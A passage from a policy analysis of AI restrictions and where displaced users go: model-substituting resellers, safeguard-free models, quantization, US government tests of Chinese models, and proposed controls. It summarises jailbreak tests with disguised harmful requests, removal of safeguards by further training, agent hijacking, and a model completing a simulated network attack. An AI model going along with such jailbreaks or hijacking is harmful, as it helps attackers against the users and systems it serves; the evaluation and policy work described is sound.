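A buyer can't see which model a reseller runs, so Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprint test. It sends a fixed set of questions to an endpoint, measures how far the answers are from those of each model in a reference collection, and identifies the closest model. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the advertised model, but their answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the reference as the official API's.

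The 11 mismatches include some that buyers might welcome:

| Nearest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| The advertised model, at a normal distance | 10 |
| The advertised model, at an unusually large distance | 3 |
| A newer or larger model from the same company | 4 |
| A different version of DeepSeek's model | 3 |
| A small open-weight model from another company | 4 |

To estimate the test's error rate, the researchers built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. The software wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed a substitution in 5%. If all 24 resellers' endpoints had served the advertised model, the software should have flagged about one, but it flagged 11.

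These error rates apply only to endpoints that pass requests on unchanged or swap the model. The trials did not cover resellers that run the right model but add hidden instructions or shorten its reasoning. The software also reports a nearest match even when nothing in its collection is very close. For GPT-5, resellers A and E both matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, but at distances of 21 and 24, compared with 13 for the official API. Their accuracy in competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do far worse. Qwen2.5-7B, which is of similar size, solved 3% of the problems in the researchers' own test. The resellers had probably altered something, but GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have produced all of those answers.

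The evidence of substitution is stronger for reseller H's GPT-4o-mini, which matched Qwen2.5-7B and was also less accurate than the real model. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%. A customer who tried the service with ordinary questions might not have noticed the difference.

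A pass doesn't prove that the service is faithful either. All three resellers passed as Gemini 2.5 Flash while getting most of the medical questions wrong. A seller can also change the model after a test, and a close enough imitation could pass.

As a check, the researchers tested statistically whether the official and resold answers could have come from the same model with the same settings. The test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. Of the 22 comparisons for each reseller, 19 differed for A, 14 for H and 7 for E. The false alarm rate was just under 5%, so chance would explain about three of the 40. The test detects that something differs but can't identify the other model, and it missed 19% of known substitutions.

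More expensive services did not seem to reproduce the official models more faithfully. Reseller A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the fingerprint of the model it served matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy. They take this to refute the idea that more expensive services are more faithful, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

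### Whether resold models are more harmful

Zhang and colleagues also sent the resellers 150 harmful requests, disguised in four known ways to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer, giving higher scores to answers that were both harmful and usable. The largest reported differences went in opposite directions.

| Model and set of requests | Official API | Resellers |
|---|---|---|
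| GPT-5-mini, 100 requests | 0.02 | 0.04 (reseller A) |
| GPT-5-mini, 50 requests | 0.01 | 0.05 (reseller A) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 requests | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 (all three) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 requests | 0.95 | About 0.82 (all three) |

Reseller A's GPT-5-mini had a harmfulness score two to five times that of the official model, but the increase was only 0.02 to 0.04. Gemini's score fell by much more, and it fell at every reseller under every disguise. Lost ability may explain this fall better than stronger safeguards, because the same endpoints failed the medical questions and a model has to understand a disguised request before it can help with it.

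On this evidence, moving to a reseller doesn't consistently make a model's answers more harmful, and it often makes them less useful for any purpose. The scores don't measure the effects of lost oversight. A developer can still filter requests that a reseller forwards, but it wouldn't recognise a banned customer who returned that way. If the reseller secretly runs an open-weight model on its own server instead, the developer of the advertised model doesn't see the requests at all.

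Resellers performed especially badly with DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public. Only one of the six DeepSeek endpoints matched the advertised model at a normal distance. Someone with enough hardware can avoid this problem by downloading the weights and running the model themselves, and Zhang and colleagues recommend self-hosted open models to researchers who don't need a frontier model. A restriction that removed this option could leave some researchers more dependent on sellers they cannot check.

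### Models without safeguards

Moving to a model without safeguards has a much larger effect on refusals. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) compares 20 modified models with 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them. All but three were simple requests with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 judged the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases.

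On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. 10a Labs quotes a lower figure for the modified models, 74.1%, from the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which gives 18.8% for the unmodified models. Anyone relying on the exact figures should check the two-page notice the journal published on Sokhansanj's article in January 2026.

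One unmodified model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Removing safeguards raised compliance with requests such as writing a phishing script from almost nothing to more than 75%, and had the smallest effect on requests for biased content. Larger models were not consistently more compliant, and the model ranked sixth for compliance had about 14 billion parameters. Only about 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the models still worked after their safeguards were removed.

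The test has three limits as a measure of harm:

- The five unmodified models are not the originals of all 20 modified ones, so part of the difference may come from comparing different model families.
- Some of the requests breach Chinese rules on social stability or the labelling of deepfakes, and would be lawful in many other countries.
- A model that complies may still give wrong or useless instructions.

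Refusal tests don't check whether someone could carry out what a model describes. They therefore can't support the claim by Andy Ogles, a member of the US House of Representatives, that models of this kind can be used to "build weapons of mass destruction" (quoted in WYSU, 2026). Ogles was among the House members to whom NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, demonstrated such models in late April 2026.

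If harm per use rose in proportion to compliance, it would be about 4.2 times as high with the modified models. A restriction would then raise total harm if more than 24% of the original use moved to them (19.2 ÷ 80.0). This rough illustration assumes that people make the same requests before and after the move and that the new model is equally capable. It applies only to people who move from a model with working safeguards to one without. That excludes people who replace an official download with an ordinary copy of the same model, which keeps the safeguards, and people who already used a model without safeguards.

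Most people who choose a safeguard-free model probably have to run it themselves or find a specialised website. On 3 October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter. A user who moves from a mainstream chatbot to a safeguard-free model therefore tends to lose both the safeguards and the provider's monitoring.

### Whether quantization weakens safeguards

Quantization rounds a model's weights, which could in principle unintentionally damage its trained refusals, just as it can damage facts the model has learned. If it did, people who moved to quantized copies would lose some protection even if they weren't looking for a model without safeguards.

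*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested three quantization methods on four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on a broad set of knowledge questions. The last two columns are for versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering.

| Bits per weight (method) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek's Llama 8B | DeepSeek's Qwen 14B |
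|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1% | 79.7% | 70.4% | 86.0% |
| 8 (AWQ) | 62.0% | 79.9% | 70.3% | 85.8% |
| 4 (AWQ) | 64.8% | 78.7% | 66.3% | 85.3% |
| 4 (GPTQ) | 58.5% | 79.2% | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| 3 (AWQ) | 42.6% | 74.6% | 60.7% | 83.5% |

Eight-bit copies lost almost no accuracy. At 4 bits, the loss depended on the model and the method. It stayed below five points with the two methods in the table, but the ordinary Llama lost almost 16 points with the third, SmoothQuant, which also compresses the model's intermediate results. At 3 bits, Llama lost a third of its accuracy, while DeepSeek's version of Qwen lost less than three points.

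Quantization had mixed effects on bias. One test uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer and measures how often the model relies on a stereotype instead. With AWQ quantization, Llama's bias score on this test rose from 3.8 to 7.0 at 4 bits and 13.0 at 3 bits, while Qwen2.5's stayed between 1.6 and 2.2. Across all the tests, Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantized models wrote text with slightly more stereotyping and unfair decisions but less toxic language. The gaps in how models treated different groups mostly stayed the same.

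These results don't show whether quantized models refuse less often, because the researchers removed refusals and empty answers before calculating their scores. Two other findings come closer, but both concern models that had already lost their safeguards. Lin and colleagues found that compressed models answered slightly fewer harmful prompts than the models they came from, and Sokhansanj found no consistent relation between quantization and compliance. A direct test would send the same unsafe requests to an ordinary release and to its 8-bit, 4-bit and 3-bit copies.

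Until someone has run that test on many models, the number of quantized copies is a poor measure of lost safeguards, because most of these copies are ordinary models made smaller. Even among the safeguard-free repositories in Sokhansanj's data, those labelled as quantized made up 47.5% of the total but received only 10.1% of downloads. The labels come from names and descriptions, so the split is approximate, but people evidently download many of these models at full precision.

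### US government tests of Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are the most likely substitutes for many people who lose access to an American model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several of them.

CAISI's first large evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the biggest performance gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's models were also far easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) and to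 hijack (get an AI agent to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's). They repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

The displacement claim tends to overlook that a more hijackable model can raise risk even when its user has no harmful purpose. A company that switches its email assistant to such a model could become an easier target for attackers, so h1 can rise even if every displaced user is honest.

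CAISI carried out the 2025 evaluation under a White House plan that called for tests of foreign AI, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers US export controls. Its report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). These facts don't make the measurements wrong, but they are reasons for outside researchers to repeat them. The evaluation also compares the Chinese models mostly with leading closed models. Of the four American models, gpt-oss is the most relevant to a user displaced from an open-weight model, so a result averaged over all four could exaggerate the difference that user would experience.

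CAISI's later evaluations were more favourable to Chinese developers on some points. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Seven months earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than American ones. CAISI reported this change, which makes a consistent bias against DeepSeek less likely.

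CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June and rates its safeguards and security as "mixed". Ordinary users can use that rating to judge what to expect from an unmodified copy, but it matters less for determined attackers, who can remove the safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore argues that assessing an open-weight model's worst case requires testing what it can do after malicious further training.

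CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. It was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or helping with attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators had given the model initial access. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

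### The weights and the developer's own service

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, so other companies can now run it on their own servers. Findings about a Chinese model can therefore apply to its weights, to its developer's API, or to both. Political bias, weak refusals and vulnerability to hijacking can come from the weights, so they can remain when a domestic company hosts the model.

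Data handling depends on who runs the service, so a government worried about where its citizens' data goes can reduce the problem by steering them to a domestic host. But a domestic host can prevent the model from helping with an attack only if it screens customers' requests.

Test results can depend on the service as well as the model. A developer can screen requests on its own service, but the downloaded weights don't include those filters. A test through the developer's API could therefore make a model look safer than its weights are. It could also make the model look less safe than it is on another host with stricter filters.

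### How far behind open models are

Displaced users who need the most advanced capabilities may not find an equally capable substitute. Estimates of the capability gap between open and closed models vary with the model and the task.

| Assessment | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
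| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| Casper and colleagues, 2026 | The best open-weight models | 6 to 12 months |

The two GLM-5.2 lags are the time between its release and the release of the American model it resembled. That model was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, for overall capability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, for cyber tasks. CAISI does not state either lag in months. *The Singapore Consensus* puts the usual lag at "only several months".

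A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability when the leading models improve quickly. This may be why GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber skills by CAISI's measure, while Kimi K3, a better model, trailed the leading American systems by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests another possible cause, distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model might copy common answers well but do worse on hard, unfamiliar problems.

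For most uses, the lag hardly limits displacement. Someone who wants help with an essay, a routine program or a fraudulent email can use a model that is six months old. The lag matters more for attacks that require the newest models. If such a model becomes unavailable, attackers may all move to an open one and still achieve less for a while. In that case the displacement rate is 100%, but h1 is lower than h0.

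The delay gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a closed model can find a new class of software flaw in January and an open model can do the same in May. If security teams get the closed model at once, they might need a month to find the flaws, a month to write fixes and a month to get most customers to install them. They would finish a month before anyone could use the open model for attacks. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to selected partners for defensive work followed this logic. Meanwhile, developers can watch for attempts to misuse the closed model and learn what attackers are trying to do.

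The delay before open models gain a capability helps defenders only if they use it to update their systems. Four months may be enough to update a web browser but not a hospital scanner that its manufacturer updates once a year. Once an open model has the capability, attackers can keep using it. A restriction helps defenders if it lengthens the delay, which depends on whose models it covers. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese, so a US limit on American open-weight models would not have delayed either.

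### Why a model on a laptop is further behind

The estimates above are for the best open-weight models. Someone who wants to avoid every provider has to use a model small enough to run on a home computer. Such a model trails the frontier by the lag of the best open models plus the time small models take to catch up with large ones. Heavy quantization can reduce performance further, as it did for the 3-bit copy of Llama.

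The small model Qwen2.5-7B almost matched the closed model GPT-4o-mini on science questions but solved fewer than a quarter as many competition mathematics problems, which suggests that small models fall short on difficult mathematics. GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model, not a frontier one, so the gap to the best closed models would be wider.

A modestly weaker model can be much worse at a long attack because small losses in reliability compound over many steps. If the 32 steps of the simulated network attack were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 93% of steps to complete the attack 10% of the time. At 90% per step, it would complete the attack about 3% of the time, and at 85%, about 0.6%. This calculation is a simplification, because real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, and an agent can sometimes retry a failed step.

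An attacker with money can avoid most of this loss by renting servers and running a large open model at full precision. The server company can close the account if it learns of the attack, even if it never reads the requests. The laptop's limits matter least for harms that require little skill from the model, such as producing large numbers of scam messages.

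## Restrictions designed to limit displacement

To compare restrictions, a policymaker needs to know which channel each one closes, where that channel's users would go next, and what evidence supports that prediction. The US government has been considering limits on Chinese open-weight models since 2025, which has produced a wide range of proposals.

### The US debate on Chinese open-weight models

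In April 2025 the House select committee on China suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese AI models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. That summer the Commerce Department drafted rules to protect American supply chains from Chinese open models, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, says the release of Kimi K3 and staff changes at the White House later helped supporters of tighter limits. Officials have considered sanctions on Chinese developers, public security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on US companies hosting Chinese models. The White House prefers banning particular models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's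 *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times.

No general ban was in force in early December 2026. The main federal restriction on use was an order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), dated 24 July but made public only on 19 October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must remove and stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on its models. The order exempts national security systems. Agencies can also request exceptions, for example where removal would affect a critical function, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

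Two proposals would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would bar the federal government from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from at least ten Chinese companies, as well as models substantially derived from those, including quantized copies. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the final defence bill but had not released its text. It was therefore unclear whether section 1651 would survive.

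The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of organisations that cannot obtain US-controlled goods and technology without a licence, which the department normally refuses. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding these firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 15 October Zhou reported that the government had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation. However, Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, was already on the list. On 23 November the department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* links this to the diversion of chips, not to Alibaba's open models.

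### The security case and the July letters

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China make the fullest case for limits in their 20 November report on a seven-month investigation. The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which US carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

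The committees also warn about attacks, citing an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Attackers who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike linked DeepSeek's model to attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

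These attacks do little to justify banning American companies from using Chinese models. An attacker abroad could still download the same weights if Airbnb stopped using Alibaba's models for customer support. A ban on use is better suited to risks created by a company's own use, such as dependence on a Chinese supplier or a hidden flaw in a model. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report "a bit handwavy" on hidden flaws, since any AI system could have some that tests miss. He notes that DoorDash, one of the companies the committees examined, already treats its models' outputs as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model files.

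On 22 July 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published a letter arguing that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would raise American startups' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey in Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products, but that figure includes models from every country, so it doesn't show how many founders the ban would affect. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies wrote that openness strengthens competition and may be important for safety. JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes both letters in an article for the Atlantic Council and asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

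Both sides have money at stake. Microsoft sells access to open models, Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI face price competition from Chinese models, and the New York Times reports that both have privately lobbied for restrictions, though OpenAI also signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to rely more on measured effects than on the companies' predictions.

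### Where users would go under each design

The table summarises the US options.

| Design | Channel it closes | Where users would probably go | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all Chinese models | Lawful use in the US, hosted or private | Most companies to American models; some users to private copies | No such ban to study |
| Ban on named models | Lawful use of those models | A similar model or a renamed derivative | Copies of withdrawn models have stayed in use |
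| Entity List | The developer's purchases from the US | Nowhere, because the weights remain available | GLM models are popular in the US despite Zhipu's listing |
| Procurement rules | Government systems and suppliers | Approved models, or personal devices | No published figures on use after the DeepSeek order |
| Security warnings | None by law | American models, for cautious companies | One company's stated plan |
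| Liability for hosts | Large US hosting companies | Smaller or foreign hosts, or private servers | A prediction by Dean Ball |

The Entity List mainly restricts what a company can buy, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. Listing a developer could slow its future training by denying it chips, but Americans can still download the models it has published. Nvidia, for example, released a quantized version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. A listing may still discourage companies from using them if they worry about their reputation or expect stricter rules later.

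The DeepSeek order and section 1651 both cover derived products, so a supplier could not comply by switching to a redistributor's smaller copy of a covered model. But procurement rules rely on suppliers knowing what their products contain, so enforcement would be hard if a supplier had bought a renamed model from somebody else. The DeepSeek order also covers tools that run in American data centres. For these tools, DHS's concern about vulnerabilities in the models applies more than its concern about data reaching China.

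Warnings and political pressure can change a company's plans without a legal ban. Cursor, a coding platform that built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor also had a commercial reason to switch, because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the competing Grok models. If Cursor moves to Grok, the displacement will be to an American developer. A bill that Congress advanced in September would add to this pressure by publicising the risks of Chinese models while promoting American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

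Liability for hosts carries the clearest risk of backfiring. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would use vague regulatory risk to make regulated companies give up Chinese models. He warned against creating so much risk that the largest cloud companies stopped offering them, because this would "drive startups to sketchier providers". Startups would have a strong incentive to keep using Chinese models because they are so much cheaper. Ball doesn't estimate how many startups would move, and some would pay for an American model or run the weights on rented servers. Ball's employer also competes with the Chinese models, although here he argues for keeping them available.

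### Governed alternatives

A governed alternative gives people who lose access to one channel a different channel that someone can monitor. One version is vetted access, in which a developer checks who a customer is before offering a capable model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic has done with Mythos for defensive security work. Another is the monitored, subsidised hosting that Gomes proposes for countries and organisations without their own computing power. The third is domestic hosting of foreign weights.

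Vetted access could help a security team whose requests look like an attacker's, but it would not help a startup that mainly wants a cheap model. Domestic hosting could keep that startup in a governed channel. A subsidy matters most to users who would otherwise run a small model on an ordinary server. None of these measures attracts users who want to avoid oversight.

The House committees instead recommend a national initiative to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren thinks a domestic alternative is necessary because companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models. Reflection AI, an American startup, released an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters in early October. A competitive American model would reduce dependence on China, but it would not restore oversight of downloaded copies.

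No trial has shown that governed alternatives keep users from moving to unmonitored channels. The workplace data are encouraging, since use of personal AI accounts fell while companies were providing managed ones, but companies were also blocking tools at the time. In August 2026, hosted open models received 60% of OpenRouter's token requests from the US, and most of those requests went to Chinese models. This is evidence that many developers accept a hosted service when one is available, but it does not show what share of all users do.

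A government could test a subsidy fairly cheaply by allocating places through a lottery. Suppose 400 organisations apply for 200 subsidised accounts on a monitored service. If, a year later, 30% of the winners and 50% of the losers run models privately, the offer has reduced private use among the winners by about two fifths. The result would hold only for organisations willing to be monitored, since others would not enter the lottery. To measure displacement, the government would also need to repeat the trial while a restriction was in force, because organisations may value a monitored service more once they have lost another option.

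### Controls where few companies act

Some controls target points that much of the activity must pass through. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points.

Repositories are one such point. A law could require large hosts to remove prohibited models within a fixed time and block exact duplicates, which might have prevented much of the re-uploading after Civitai's ban. If the duty applied to all large hosts, users would have to look for smaller ones, and many casual users might not bother. Duties on large redistributors could reach many compressed copies quickly, at least until other accounts replaced them. These duties also suit models built for a clearly abusive purpose, such as sexual images of real people, better than general models whose uses are mostly lawful.

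Restrictions could also apply to cloud companies, because anyone without expensive hardware has to rent it to run a very large model. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips already requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The rule limits Chinese companies to roughly the computing power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. That limit suits a rule about training models but would miss most misuse. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters fits on eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, or about 2% of the limit. Customer checks aimed at misuse would therefore have to cover much smaller rentals, including those of many ordinary businesses.

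Providers also have to check their customers honestly. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November and that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. If only some providers check their customers, the customers who most need checking can go to those that don't. Anthropic says its new defences against distillation cut extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%, but it has asked other providers to adopt similar ones because distillation could otherwise move to less protected services in the same way.

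### Safeguards built in before release

A developer can also try to limit a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it. An ability the model lacks is also missing from every quantized copy unless somebody trains the model to acquire it, whereas an external filter can be left out. Users therefore don't gain the ability by switching from the official release to a redistributor's copy, though they can still switch to an older or different model.

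One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues review studies in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks and made that knowledge somewhat harder to add later. One filtering process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. The method seems to work better for whole technical fields than for simple tendencies such as toxicity. In cybersecurity, attack and defence need much of the same knowledge, so it is unclear whether filtering can separate them.

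Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal expensive. The expense could deter casual users more than well-funded attackers. The House committees put the current cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars, which a criminal group could afford.

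Some Chinese developers have begun to limit models before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Their report doesn't describe the methods. Testing only the released model could not show whether further training would restore the missing skills. Anyone who wants those skills can still use Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

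In a staged release, the developer first offers limited access to the model, watches how people use it, and then decides whether to publish the weights. Z.ai took a related approach with GLM-5.3, reviewing the model's security risks and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August. Until the weights are published, users can switch to another model only if a comparable one is already available, and the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

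### Gomes's hardware proposal

Gomes wants to keep weights open and put the controls in the chips. His main example, a proposal called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), would place an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks whether the chip follows agreed rules. The chip could then produce a cryptographically signed statement of what it had done, which others could verify. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system.

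He proposes starting with three rules:

- Chips must produce a signed record of any training run above a set amount of computing power.
- The most capable models must be tied to attested installations, to prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips must report periodically that they comply, and lose some of their capability if they don't.

The first rule has the same gap he criticises in the EU's thresholds, because a log of large training runs would not record the removal of safeguards. The second is hard to combine with open weights. Once the weights are public, tying a model to particular installations works only if other chips block unapproved copies, which existing chips will not do.

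Gomes acknowledges that chips without these controls would remain in use for years. He compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, in which new products met stricter standards while old ones wore out. The comparison is less reassuring for displacement, because older chips would be an obvious choice for anyone avoiding the rules. For offline use, he suggests operating licences that a chip can check locally and that expire unless the owner renews them. These could cover disconnected military or industrial systems, but only those using the new chips.

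Existing secure hardware is also limited because most confidential computing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, runs on ordinary processors. In one study Gomes cites, graphics processors ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors on average. Until graphics processors have equally strong protection, the method suits small models better than the largest ones.

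Consumer devices pose the hardest problem. The transition Gomes describes concerns chips in data centres, but many quantized models run on laptops. Exempting laptops would preserve the private channel central to his displacement argument, while covering them would put a compliance monitor in personal computers. He says chips could prove a general fact, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the details. But the rules could be updated, so a government that controlled them could later demand more information. Sharing control among several states would reduce this risk but make agreement harder.

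Gomes himself warns that overly strict rules could push users towards ungoverned alternatives. Chipmakers would also have to cooperate or be forced to. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders agreed to include in the defence bill, is intended to show which country an exported chip is in. That would help detect smuggling, but a chip's location doesn't reveal which model it is running.

### The case for restricting despite displacement

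Supporters of restrictions can argue for withholding the most dangerous models even if many users would find substitutes. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, but publication is irreversible. Even a delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. The strongest open models are also hard to run privately, so withholding them leaves people who avoid every provider with weaker models.

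A simple calculation shows how much displacement this argument can tolerate. Let p be the chance that a model turns out to be seriously dangerous during a delay, H the harm from having released it in that case, and s the share of that harm that withholding it would prevent. If B is the benefit lost by waiting, delay is worthwhile when

p × s × H > B.

Suppose p is 5%, H is 1,000 and B is 10. Delay is then worthwhile if it prevents more than 20% of the harm, even if substitutes let the rest happen.

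Opponents can reply that s may be close to zero. If another developer publishes an equally dangerous model a month later, an American delay prevents only a month of harm. Delay also prevents little harm if attackers can get nearly the same results from an older model, or can rent enough hardware to run a large one. The case for delay is strongest when a model is clearly ahead of every public alternative, or when several countries agree to wait.

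B can also be larger than it first appears, because defenders use open models too. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used Nvidia's quantized copy of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion. A rule against Chinese models or their derivatives could have removed that option. Brookings also warns that bans invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate.

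Supporters can answer that vetted access would meet defenders' needs, but this depends on how quickly a provider can approve an investigator in an emergency and whether it accepts small companies and foreign hospitals as well as large American firms. A developer could measure both during a staged release by recording who applied, how long approval took and what rejected applicants used instead.
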